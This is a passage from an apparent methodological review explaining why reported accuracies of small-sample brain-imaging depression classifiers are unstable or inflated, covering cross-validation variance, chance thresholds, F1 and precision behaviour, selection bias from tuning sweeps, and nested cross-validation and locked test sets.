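Here σ² is the variance of the error on one person, ω is the covariance between the errors on two people in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between the errors on two people in different folds. Bengio and Grandvalet show that an unbiased estimate of the variance could only be a weighted sum of products of these errors. The expected value of any such sum is a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²), where μ is the average error. To match the true variance in every case, the weights a, b and c would have to be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add to 1. But the μ² terms cancel only if the weights add to 0, so no weights meet both conditions.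 In their simulations, ignoring the correlations could make the variance estimate wrong by as much as the variance itself.

As a result, confidence intervals based on folds are too narrow. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, found that such intervals can miss the true error two to three times as often as they should. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports a larger gap across 1,833 real datasets and three common algorithms, where 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 55 percent of the time and were too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. Replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with the larger one used for small numbers of observations raised coverage only to 70 percent.

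The same mistake affects comparisons between two models. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), one model beats another by an average of 2.5 points over 50 test folds (ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times), with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the 50 differences were independent, the test statistic would be 0.025 / (0.040 / √50), or 4.4, well above the value of about 2 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. An approximate correction by Nadeau and Bengio replaces 1/50 in the variance with 1/50 plus the ratio of test people to training people, here 1/9. This lowers the statistic to 1.7, so the improvement could be luck.

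Repeating the whole procedure with new random splits helps somewhat. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, compared a single split, with 20 percent of the data for testing, with the average over many random splits. On tissue images and text data, 20 splits reduced the variance by as much as a test set up to 11 times larger would have done. In a study of 50 people, a single split tests 10, so a gain equivalent to a test set five times larger only matches ordinary cross-validation, which tests all 50, while an 11-fold gain would exceed it. Repeated splits can do better than ordinary cross-validation because many different networks label each person. When the networks disagree, the average of their results is a fraction, which varies less than a single right or wrong answer.

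The gain depended heavily on the algorithm, and the calculation leaves out the variation in true accuracy between models trained on different people. Adding splits can also reduce the variation only so far, because every split reuses the same participants. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, found almost no benefit from repeating cross-validation 5 or 20 times on random data, but they started from a full cross-validation rather than a single split, which already provides much of the possible gain.

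### Random seeds

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as which people go into which fold and what weights a network has before training. It should not affect how well depression can be detected, but with little data it changes the score. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) reports results from a network retrained with different seeds on the same recordings. In nested cross-validation that kept each person's data together, the median balanced accuracy for four of the seeds was 75.9, 76.3, 77.1 and 80.5 percent. The gap of almost five points is larger than many of the improvements that papers present as progress.

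### The score a useless classifier can reach

With two equal groups, a classifier that has learned nothing will score 50 percent on average, but in a small sample it will often score well above that. Combrisson and Jerbi created 100 sets of random numbers, assigned the labels at random, and applied three types of classifier with ten-fold cross-validation. Any accuracy above 50 percent was therefore luck, yet with fewer than 100 cases some reached 70 percent. They saw similar results in real brain recordings made before a task began, when the signals could not yet contain information about it.

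The binomial distribution gives the probability that a guesser labels at least z of n people correctly:

P(z) = Σ (from i = z to n) of C(n, i) × 0.5ⁿ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. From this, Combrisson and Jerbi calculated the accuracy that a two-group classifier must exceed before researchers can rule out guessing at a given level of significance:

| People tested | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 |
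|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| 60 | 60.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| 200 | 56.0% | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 57.0% |

These thresholds assume that predictions are independent, but cross-validated predictions are not, so the thresholds can be too lenient for samples under 100. A permutation test avoids this assumption. Researchers shuffle the diagnoses at random and rerun the entire analysis, repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled data give an accuracy at least as high as the real data.

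Passing such a test shows only that a classifier's true accuracy is above 50 percent. A result of 40 out of 50 is far above the chance threshold, but the true accuracy could still be 67 percent.

Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, proposes a stricter criterion. Instead of the measured error, researchers would report an upper limit on the true error and accept that a brain measurement distinguishes two groups only if that limit is below 50 percent. For n independent test people, the simplest version adds the following amount to the measured error:

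√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With δ = 0.05, the limit holds with 95 percent confidence. A classifier tested on 50 people must exceed 67 percent accuracy to count as better than guessing, and one tested on 20 people must exceed 77 percent. These thresholds are higher than the binomial ones because the formula uses the largest possible variance. If a classifier is right on 40 of 50 people, its true accuracy is at least 63 percent, with the same confidence.

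Gorriz warns against applying this formula directly to cross-validation folds and derives another version for them. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two folds' accuracy estimates, K folds are worth only

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. A single round of cross-validation cannot reveal ρ, for the reason that Bengio and Grandvalet proved, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a correction.

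Gorriz also argues that in small, mixed samples it can be better to train and test on the same people and apply a penalty for the overlap, because a fold may contain hardly anyone from a rare subgroup. He supports this with simulations of linear classifiers that use a handful of measurements. This approach offers little help with the networks used in depression research, because they can fit their training data perfectly whatever the labels are.

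### How selective publication turns random error into inflation

Random error alone does not make the average study too optimistic, since low scores are about as likely as high ones. Published accuracies are biased upward because, as Flint and colleagues point out, teams that happen to underestimate their classifier's accuracy are much less likely to publish the result.

Suppose that many teams each test a classifier with a true accuracy of 61 percent, and that journals publish only results significantly above chance at the 5 percent level. With 20 people in the test group, a team needs at least 15 correct labels. About 15 percent of teams reach that, and their average accuracy is 78 percent. With 50 people, about 39 percent of teams pass, averaging 68 percent accuracy, and with 100, about 70 percent pass, averaging 63 percent. Even though every team reports its result honestly, the average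 published accuracy is too high, and the error is larger for smaller test groups.

Varoquaux considers this filter a possible reason why larger neuroimaging studies report lower accuracy. He notes that large samples may also be harder to classify because they contain a more varied mix of patients and scanners. Both effects probably exist. But Flint and colleagues drew the small and large samples in their simulation at random from the same pool, so a difference in the mix of patients cannot explain why the small ones produced so many more extreme scores.

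Luck and selective publication alone cannot explain accuracies of 95 percent on samples of about 60 people. In the leave-one-out experiment, the highest accuracy among 1,000 samples of 60 people was 82 percent. If the true accuracy were 61 percent, the probability of scoring 90 percent or more on 60 independent test people would be below one in 100,000, and there are far too few unpublished studies to make up for that. Accuracies of 95 percent must have a further cause, such as a choice of participants that made the task easier, a score picked from many settings, or information about the test people reaching the model.

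## Why precision, recall and F1 move even more than accuracy

Accuracy is calculated from everyone in the test group, recall from only the patients, and precision from only the people the classifier labels as depressed. In a study of 100 people, each of these smaller groups may contain 20 people or fewer, so precision and recall vary more from sample to sample than accuracy does. Precision, recall and F1 also depend on analysis choices, such as the classification cut-off and the way researchers average their results.

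### A worked example with 20 patients

Suppose researchers test a classifier on 96 people, 20 of whom have depression. It finds 10 of the patients and wrongly labels 4 of the 76 healthy people as depressed. The intervals below come from the Wilson formula.

| | Calculation | Score | People it rests on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82/96 | 85.4% | 96 | 77–91% |
| Specificity | 72/76 | 94.7% | 76 | 87–98% |
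| Recall | 10/20 | 50.0% | 20 | 30–70% |
| Precision | 10/14 | 71.4% | 14 | 45–88% |
| F1 | 20/34 | 58.8% | 24 | 39–76% |

F1 excludes the 72 true negatives, so it depends only on the other 24 people: 10 patients found, 10 missed and 4 false alarms. If J is the share of these 24 who are true positives, F1 equals 2J/(1 + J). Here J is 10 out of 24, and its interval of 24 to 61 percent converts to an F1 between 39 and 76 percent.

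Calling everyone healthy would give an accuracy of 79.2 percent, which lies inside the confidence interval around the classifier's 85.4 percent. If the classifier found two more patients, its accuracy would rise by 2 points, to 87.5 percent, but its F1 would rise by 8 points, to 66.7 percent. A paper could present the higher F1 as a clear improvement, although it depends on two people. To measure a recall of 50 percent to within 10 points, researchers would need about 96 patients, or 460 people in all at this ratio of patients to controls.

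Cross-validation divides the patients into even smaller groups. With four stratified folds, each fold has 24 people, including five patients, so recall in a fold can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. If the true recall is 50 percent, the recall measured in a given fold has a 37.5 percent chance of being either 20 percent or less, or 80 percent or more.

Recall and specificity also vary more than accuracy in published results. *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder* (Crema, De Francesco and colleagues, 2026) lists a classifier that combined two types of brain scan from 58 patients and 63 controls. Over ten folds, the standard deviation was 10.3 points for accuracy, 17.4 for recall and 12.8 for specificity. For folds with about six patients and six controls, the binomial formula predicts 11, 17 and 14 points, so chance alone could explain nearly all of the variation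 between folds.

### How the mix of patients and controls changes precision and F1

Precision depends on the ratio of patients to controls because it combines results from both groups. Recall and specificity do not change when researchers recruit more patients or more controls, provided they recruit the same kinds of people.

Let π be the share of patients in the test group (the prevalence), R the recall and S the specificity. True positives then make up Rπ of the whole group. Controls make up 1 − π, and the classifier wrongly labels a share 1 − S of them, so false positives make up (1 − S)(1 − π). Precision is the true positives divided by all positive calls:

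precision = Rπ / (Rπ + (1 − S)(1 − π))

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Since TP and FN together are all the patients, the same substitution gives:

F1 = 2Rπ / (Rπ + (1 − S)(1 − π) + π)

The table applies these formulas to the classifier from the worked example, with its recall and specificity unchanged:

| Share of patients in the test group | 50% | 20.8% (the example) | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.5% | 71.4% | 51.4% |
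| F1 | 64.4% | 58.8% | 50.7% |
| Accuracy | 72.4% | 85.4% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy of calling everyone healthy | 50.0% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

When patients make up a smaller share of the sample, the same classifier has a lower F1 and a higher accuracy. An F1 from a study with equal groups is therefore not comparable with one from a study in which a fifth of the participants are patients.

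*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns against balancing the test set by discarding members of the larger group. This may be reasonable in training, but in testing it makes precision and F1 misleading. Recruiting equal numbers of patients and controls has the same effect. Researchers can correct precision by recalculating it with a realistic prevalence, which usually gives a lower figure for a clinic or screening programme.

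### Averaging over classes

The F1 of 58.8 percent treats depression as the positive class. For the healthy class, the same predictions give 91.1 percent. Papers often combine the two scores, and the result depends on the method:

| | Method | Worked example | Calling everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for depression | Patients are the positive class | 58.8% | 0% |
| Macro F1 | Plain average of the two class scores | 75.0% | 44.2% |
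| Weighted F1 | Average weighted by class size | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Micro F1 | Adds up the counts for both classes first | 85.4% | 79.2% |

Micro F1 equals accuracy when each person gets exactly one label. Each mislabelled person is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so the totals here are 82 true positives, 14 false positives and 14 false negatives. Micro precision, recall and F1 are all 82/96.

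Weighted and micro F1 can hide poor results on the smaller class. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis*, a 2022 paper on recognising brief facial movements, found that both made a network look better than it was. Macro F1 gives the classes equal weight, but Heidelberg University's *Macro F1 and macro F1* (2019) describes confusion over how to calculate it. Averaging precision and recall over the classes before taking their harmonic mean gives 75.8 percent instead of 75.0 percent in this example.

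### Averaging over folds

Suppose the 96 people in the example were divided into four folds as follows:

| Fold | Patients found | Patients missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Pooled counts | 10 | 10 | 4 | 71.4% | 50.0% | 58.8% |

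Pooling the counts gives an F1 of 58.8 percent, but averaging the four fold scores gives 52.4 percent. Leaving out fold 4, where precision is undefined, raises the average to 69.8 percent. Also averaging precision and recall before calculating F1 gives 71.3 percent. Accuracy is 85.4 percent whether it is pooled or averaged over all four folds.

In fold 4, the classifier labelled nobody as depressed, so precision is zero divided by zero. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows that scikit-learn, a common Python library, returns 0, 1 or an undefined value, depending on a setting. The average precision over the four folds would be 57.5 percent, 82.5 percent or, if the undefined value is skipped, 76.7 percent. Such folds are common in small studies. With ten stratified folds of two patients each, this classifier would have about an 84 percent chance of labelling nobody as depressed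 in at least one fold.

Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times on 1,000 cases, with classifiers whose true F1 they knew. Calculating F1 from the counts of correct and incorrect predictions pooled across folds gave an almost unbiased result. Averaging the folds' F1 scores gave one that was too low, because missing one more positive case lowers a fold's F1 by more than finding one more raises it. Skipping folds in which the classifier predicted no positives made F1 too high when positive cases were rare, since the classifier had done badly in those folds. The biases were much smaller when a quarter of the cases were positive, but each fold then had 25 positive cases, five times as many as in the example above.

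For the AUC, Forman and Scholz instead recommend calculating it in each fold and averaging the results, because each fold has its own trained network and a score of 0.6 from one network may mean something different from 0.6 from another. In one of their tests, the average over four folds was 92 percent, but putting all the scores into a single ranking gave 80 percent. In small samples, however, the fold AUCs vary widely and a fold without patients has no AUC, according to *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation*, a 2018 paper. Its alternative is to leave out every possible pair of one patient and one control in turn, which would require training 1,520 networks in the worked example.

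### The effect of the decision threshold

Moving the cut-off changes every score except the AUC. If a lower cut-off in the worked example finds 15 patients instead of 10 but causes 15 false alarms instead of 4, recall rises to 75 percent, precision falls to 50 percent, and F1 barely changes, at 60 percent. Accuracy falls to 79.2 percent, the same as calling everyone healthy. The AUC stays the same because the network has not changed and still ranks the 96 people in the same order.

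A cut-off that works for one group may also fail in another if the network's outputs shift, as happened when Jiang and colleagues moved their EEG classifier between collections. Crema and colleagues cite what seems to be a more dramatic case. They report that a classifier's accuracy of 75 percent in the training set dropped to a specificity of 32 percent in an independent group. The original study, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Development and evaluation of a multimodal marker of major depressive disorder*, does not support this account. (This is a different study from the fNIRS one described earlier.)

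Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three types of classifier on structural and diffusion MRI from 147 patients and 52 controls, then tested them on 83 other patients and 25 other controls. The support vector machine correctly labelled 73 of the patients and 8 of the controls. The same predictions give an accuracy of 75 percent (81 of 108) but a specificity of 32 percent (8 of 25). Accuracy had been 74 percent in cross-validation on the training group, so it did not drop in testing. The test group came from the same research projects as the training group, so the results give little indication of how the classifier would do at a new clinic.

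The accuracy was misleading because most participants were patients. Labelling everyone depressed would have been right for 76.9 percent of the test group, slightly more than the support vector machine achieved, and would have given a higher F1, 86.9 percent against 84.4 percent. The random forest had the best accuracy, 78.7 percent, but correctly labelled only 4 of the 25 controls. Specificity was the unstable score in this study because there were so few controls. The support vector machine's specificity was 32 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 15 to 54 percent.

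Yang, Zhang and colleagues used a cut-off of 50 percent. When about three-quarters of the training group are patients, a classifier that can hardly tell the groups apart will give almost everyone a more than 50 percent probability of being a patient. The researchers report that raising the cut-off did not improve the results. Adding artificial controls to the training data raised specificity to 30–49 percent but cut recall from 95–99 percent to 51–74 percent. The support vector machine's AUC in the test group was only 0.64, so it ranked people poorly and no cut-off could have made it accurate.

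Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that doctors should set the cut-off according to the consequences of each kind of error. For a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, a common cut-off is 10 percent, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer patient who correctly gets one. Choosing the cut-off that maximises the sum of recall and specificity assumes that both matter equally, which is rarely true in medicine.

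### Which score answers which question

| Question | Suitable score | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients does the classifier find? | Recall | False alarms |
| How many healthy people does it clear? | Specificity | Missed patients |
| How likely is a person labelled depressed to have depression? | Precision, at a realistic prevalence | Missed patients |
| Does it do better than guessing when the groups differ in size? | Balanced accuracy | Which group has more errors |
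| Does it rank patients above controls? | AUC | Whether the cut-off and probabilities are right |
| How closely do predictions and diagnoses agree overall? | Matthews correlation (MCC) | Which kind of error is more common |

F1 is missing from the table because it has no simple meaning for a patient or a doctor. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 measures against two criteria. A model with the correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and the measure should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that met neither. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) add that F1's use of the harmonic mean has little theoretical justification. F1 can still be useful for comparing models on the same test group if researchers calculate it the same way for each model.

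Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal group sizes, but it is still imprecise when one group is small. In the worked example it is 72.4 percent, with a margin of about 11 points, compared with about 7 for accuracy, because half the score depends on the 20 patients. A classifier with recall and specificity of 72.4 percent each would get the same score, although it would miss far fewer patients and produce many more false positives. The MCC uses all four counts and is 0.51 in the example, but it also depends on the mix of patients and controls. With the same recall and specificity, it would fall to 0.45 if only 10 percent of the sample were patients.

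In principle, the AUC does not depend on the mix of patients and controls, but it does not show whether a model's probabilities are badly scaled. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though no patient would reach a 10 percent cut-off.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that any single score loses information from the confusion matrix. It found that some papers justified macro F1 by citing unequal class sizes, and others justified the MCC the same way. If researchers publish the four pooled counts, readers can calculate every score in this section except the AUC.

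## How reporting the best of many settings raises the score

Researchers usually train more than one version of a network. They may try ten values of k and report the highest of the ten accuracies. Each accuracy is an unbiased estimate on its own, but the highest is usually too high, even if no value of k is better than the others.

### The highest of several noisy scores

A measured accuracy is the setting's true accuracy plus an error that depends on who was in the test group. If ten settings are equally good, the one with the highest score is the one with the luckiest error. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, argue that because a fair estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that the best of K independent estimates exceeds the true accuracy is 1 − (1/2)^K. For ten settings that is 99.9 percent.

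With normally distributed errors, the highest of m independent scores exceeds the true value by an average of 1.16 standard errors for m = 5, 1.54 for m = 10, 2.25 for m = 50 and 2.51 for m = 100. Most of the excess therefore comes from the first few settings, and trying ten times as many adds only about one standard error.

In practice the scores are correlated, because researchers test every setting on the same people and an unusual patient tends to fool all the versions of a network. Suppose that any two scores have a correlation of r. Each error then has a shared part, which raises or lowers all the scores together and has no influence on which one wins, and a separate part, which decides the winner. The separate part has a standard deviation of SE × √(1 − r). If e(m) is the multiplier for m settings (1.54 for ten), the expected best score is:

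p + e(m) × SE × √(1 − r)

Suppose a classifier is tested on 50 people and its true accuracy is 60 percent at each of ten values of k. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 points. The best of the ten scores should be near 71 percent if they are independent, and near 65 percent if the correlation between them is 0.8.

| Settings compared | 50 people, independent scores | 50 people, correlation 0.8 | 500 people, independent scores |
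|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| 50 | 75.6% | 67.0% | 64.9% |

With a correlation of 0.8, any two settings label about five of the 50 people differently, compared with 24 for independent settings. Researchers who have saved their predictions can estimate the excess without knowing r. They can calculate d, the share of the n people to whom two settings typically give different labels, and replace SE × √(1 − r) with √(d / (2n)), which is equal to it.

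In practice, some settings are usually better than others, so trying many can also find a better network. Tuning is a fine way to build a classifier, but it is an error to report the score used to choose a network as that network's accuracy. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces this distinction to the statistician Stone, who pointed out that choosing a model and assessing it require different forms of cross-validation.

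### Other choices that act like a sweep

The number m includes every version whose test score the researchers saw before deciding what to report. A team that tries three architectures, four brain atlases and two ways of cleaning the signal has 24 combinations, which raises the expected best score by 1.95 standard errors if the scores are independent. Changing from five folds to ten or rerunning everything with a new random seed also increases m. Readers usually cannot tell how large m was. Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *I tried a bunch of things*, note that methods sections typically leave out the analyses a team ran while still adjusting its method.

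Reporting the best fold also raises the score. Alotaibi and colleagues did this with ten test folds of about 238 people each, and chance alone should put the best fold about four percentage points above the average.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, choosing the best of ten random seeds raised the AUC on tabular datasets by an average of 4.5 points. In a separate test on larger datasets cut down to fixed sizes, the gain was 13.7 points with 50 cases, 10.5 with 100 and 0.5 with 10,000. The effect also depends on the algorithm. For random forests on the full-size datasets, choosing the best of ten seeds added 1.6 points and the best of 100 added 2.6. Logistic regression gained nothing, because its training reaches the same solution whatever the seed. Neural networks start from random weights, so choosing the best seed can raise their scores too.

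Choosing the best of ten model configurations on the test data raised the AUC by 4.0 points on average and by 11.5 points with 50 cases. These figures overstate the bias, because the baseline was a configuration chosen at random and some configurations really are better than others. The gain was still 3.9 points with 10,000 cases, where noise has little effect on the scores.

### Stopping at the best epoch

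Networks that learn in steps can also be selected by epoch, meaning one pass through the training participants. Accuracy on people outside the training data varies from epoch to epoch, so many programs save the weights from the epoch with the best validation score. If the same people are used for validation and testing, choosing among 100 epochs is a sweep of 100 strongly correlated settings.

Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning*, measured this on EEG recordings from 81 people for Parkinson's disease and 88 for dementia. They trained four networks for up to 100 epochs, stopped when the validation error had not improved for 15 epochs, and restored the best weights. One version used the same people's data to decide when to stop and to compute the score, while the nested version used separate people for each.

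Each network had 30 test groups, ten for each of the two diseases and ten for a third task on hand movements. The nested score was higher than the ordinary one in only four to nine of these groups, depending on the network. Part of the drop in scores under nesting may come from smaller training sets, since nesting sets aside a tenth of the remaining people for validation.

Leave-one-out testing removes that explanation, because nesting then takes only one person out of the training set. It also makes the problem worse, because all the windows in a person's recording have the same diagnosis and the program can stop at whichever epoch happens to classify that person correctly. Under this scheme, the network DeepConvNet reached a median balanced accuracy of 100 percent for Parkinson's disease, compared with 53.3 percent over ten ordinary folds. Medians over single people exaggerate the contrast,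 since a classifier that is entirely right about just over half of them has a median of 100 percent. But for both diseases and all four networks, fewer than 10 percent of people had a better score in the nested version. The smallest of the four networks also replaced DeepConvNet in first place when different people were used for stopping and scoring.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* found a much smaller average effect. Using the test data to decide when to stop training added 0.8 points to the AUC, but half of its datasets had more than about 1,900 cases, and its test groups contained far more than one person.

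### Experiments on data without any signal

A clean way to measure selection bias is to tune a classifier on data with no signal. Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each class, with 6,000 random features unrelated to the class. For a shrunken centroids classifier, they tried many values of one setting and kept the value with the lowest error in ten-fold cross-validation. For a support vector machine, they searched a grid of two settings using leave-one-out cross-validation. They then tested each selected classifier on 20,000 new samples.

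The winning settings averaged 50 percent accuracy on the new samples, as expected for data with no signal. With shrunken centroids, their cross-validated accuracy averaged 62.2 percent and exceeded 70 percent in 18.5 percent of the datasets. With the support vector machine, it averaged 58.3 percent and exceeded 70 percent in 22.2 percent of the datasets. The paper's abstract gives this last figure as 38 percent, which does not match its results table. So about one team in five with 40 participants and data with no signal could have reported more than 70 percent accuracy after tuning only one or two settings, without training on the test cases.

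Hosseini and colleagues tested the same idea on real brain recordings, whose noise is more complicated than random numbers. They used EEG from 24 volunteers who had watched a stream of letters containing one or two digits, and shuffled the one-digit and two-digit labels so that they were unrelated to the recordings. In each of 1,000 rounds, they tried 40 versions of a classifier on 12 of the volunteers with five-fold cross-validation, kept the best, and applied its settings to the other 12.

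The winner's AUC averaged 0.516 on the volunteers used for tuning and 0.500 on the others. The bias is small partly because each score averaged many moments in the recording across 12 people, which made it much steadier than an accuracy measured on 50 people. The excess was about 1.1 standard deviations of the noise in a score. The best of 40 independent versions would have had an excess of about 2.2, so the 40 scores must have been strongly correlated. Even a bias this small can mislead. In one example the researchers picked by hand, the winning version passed a significance test over long stretches of the recording, but the same settings found nothing in the other 12 volunteers.

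Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned two settings of a classifier on 13 standard datasets that do contain a signal. They compared tuning once on all the data with tuning separately within each of ten folds. Tuning once made the error rate look lower on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The difference was largest on breast cancer data, where the estimated error was 26.3 percent instead of 27.5 percent.

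Differences of about one point are smaller than those of Varma and Simon, but they came from larger samples, with hundreds or thousands of cases. They still matter because new methods often beat old ones by no more than that. Cawley and Talbot showed this with another common shortcut, in which researchers tune on the first five splits of the data and use the median settings for all the splits. Three classifiers were practically tied under proper tuning, but when one of them was tuned with the shortcut, it appeared significantly better than the other two.

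Heavy tuning can also make the classifier itself worse. Cawley and Talbot drew 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases each and let an algorithm adjust the settings step by step to reduce the cross-validated error. That error fell throughout all 100 steps, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 and then rose, because the algorithm had begun to fit the peculiarities of each dataset.

### Nested cross-validation, step by step

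Nested cross-validation treats the choice of settings as part of training and repeats it in every fold. With 50 people and ten values of k, it could work like this:

1. The researchers divide the 50 people into ten outer folds of five and set one fold aside.
2. They divide the other 45 into five inner folds of nine.
3. For each value of k, they train on 36 people and score the remaining nine, and rotate until each value has a score on all 45.
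4. They keep the value of k with the best score and train a new network with it on all 45 people. The inner folds also decide how many epochs this training should last.
5. They test this network once on the five people they set aside.
6. They repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other nine outer folds and pool the 50 predictions.

The five people in an outer fold do not affect the choice of k used to classify them, so a k that does well by chance does not inflate the score. The same method can cover other choices. *Channel Selected Stratified Nested Cross Validation* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease, uses the inner folds to choose which EEG electrodes to keep.

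In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation removed the optimistic bias but left a slight pessimistic one. For shrunken centroids on data without signal, the nested accuracy averaged 45.8 percent instead of 50. This is probably because leaving out one sample puts its class in the minority, which also lowered the dummy classifier's score in the experiment by Flint and colleagues. Varma and Simon attribute the gap to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but a smaller training set cannot lower accuracy when there is no signal to learn. When the data contained a signal, the support vector machine's nested accuracy was 64.7 percent and its true accuracy was 68.0 percent.

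The example above takes 50 inner runs and one final run for each outer fold, or 510 runs in all, compared with 100 for an ordinary ten-fold sweep. Yan, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *HDGNN-Mamba2*, needed about 15 hours on one graphics card to run one ten-fold evaluation of a depression classifier on data from 533 people. At that rate, 510 runs would take about a month. With 50 people each run is much shorter, so computing time is a weak excuse for skipping the inner runs.

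The more serious drawback of nesting in a small study is that the networks used to choose k are trained on only 36 participants. Their scores are so noisy that the choice may be close to random. The chosen k may also differ between outer folds, in which case the final accuracy doesn't describe any single value of k. Nesting doesn't enlarge the small test group either, so the standard error is still about seven points.

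Nested cross-validation corrects only for the bias from choices made inside the loop. If a team looks at the nested accuracy, changes the architecture, reruns everything and reports the better result, it is again picking the higher of two noisy scores. Including every architecture in the inner loop would solve this in principle, but *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* says this takes an extreme amount of computation and is hard to apply when each method has its own settings to tune. After comparing 124 results on the same data, the paper advises never reporting only the best one.

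### The locked test set

As a simpler alternative to nested cross-validation, researchers can set some participants aside before any analysis, do all their tuning on the rest, write down the final settings, and then test once on the group they set aside. Hosseini and colleagues call this group a lock box, because researchers often use "test set" and "held-out set" for data they have already looked at. A lock box keeps the team's choices from inflating the score, including choices it made by instinct or forgot to record, which nested cross-validation cannot account for.

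A locked test set leaves fewer people for training and tuning. If a study of 50 people locks away ten, only 40 remain, and the measured accuracy of a classifier whose true accuracy is 60 percent has a margin of error of about 30 points in either direction. Nested cross-validation is therefore a better use of the data in a study of 50. A locked set makes sense when the sample has several hundred people or when a second hospital can supply a new group.

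A lock box, meaning data held back for the final test, gives an unbiased score only if it is used once. *Predicting recovery following stroke* tested several algorithms on one lock box, and notes that the best one's score again benefits from luck and that ideally a second lock box would be used to measure the winner. With 40 people in the lock box and four algorithms whose true accuracy is 60 percent, the best score would average up to 68 percent.

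Hosseini and colleagues also recommend blind analysis, a method from particle physics that doesn't require setting any participants aside. Researchers settle the cleaning steps and other choices without seeing how those choices affect the result. This works for decisions such as which recordings are too noisy to use, but researchers can't use it to choose the best k, since that requires comparing accuracies.

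### Sweeps in recent papers, and the meaning of a plateau

*Graph Learning for Cross-Subject, Cross-Population EEG Emotion Decoding* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sweep over K, the order of the graph convolution, which is roughly how many links information can cross within one layer. The results show how little we can conclude from such comparisons. In this sweep, the graph network uses EEG to tell whether a person is watching a cheerful or a sad film clip; it does not diagnose depression. The dataset has 15 participants, and each in turn was left out for testing.

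| Order K | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 7.7 points |
| 4 | 92.8% | 5.5 points |
| 8 | 91.6% | not stated alongside the mean |

The three averages lie within 1.2 points of one another, while the participants' scores vary by 5.5 points or more. The standard error of an average over 15 people is between 1.4 and 2.0 points. Because the same people took part in all three tests, the differences are somewhat more reliable than these standard errors imply, but establishing a gap of half a point would require comparing each person's scores across the tests.

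He and colleagues state that they fixed their main settings before the evaluation and ran the sweeps afterwards to check sensitivity. Another sweep supports this, since they kept eight layers, which scored 92.8 percent, even though ten scored 93.6 percent. If the settings were fixed in advance, the sweep adds no selection bias to the headline figure, however noisy it is.

Yan and colleagues handled their k in a similar way. Their network keeps the ten most informative of 264 brain regions, a number they set beforehand without tuning. They also used a separate tenth of each training set to decide when to stop training. The network reached 83.9 percent, 0.3 points more than the best rival, a difference they report as not significant (p = 0.73). They were less strict about the personal data the network receives with the scan. They compared sex alone (80.9 percent), sex and education (81.4),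 sex and age (82.8), and all three (83.9) on the same ten folds that produced the headline figure, and presented the best combination as the final model. With 533 people, choosing the best of four equally good options would add at most about 1.6 points, and less if the scores are correlated. In a study of 50 people, the same choice could add five points.

Researchers often defend a sweep over k by pointing out that accuracy barely changes across a wide range of values, and that a result that depended on luck would not be so stable. This is a good argument against one specific concern, that choosing the best k inflated the score. If ten values of k score between 79 and 81 percent, the best is at most two points above the others, so choosing it cannot have added much. Reporting the average over those values, or the accuracy at a k fixed in advance, removes even that small gain.

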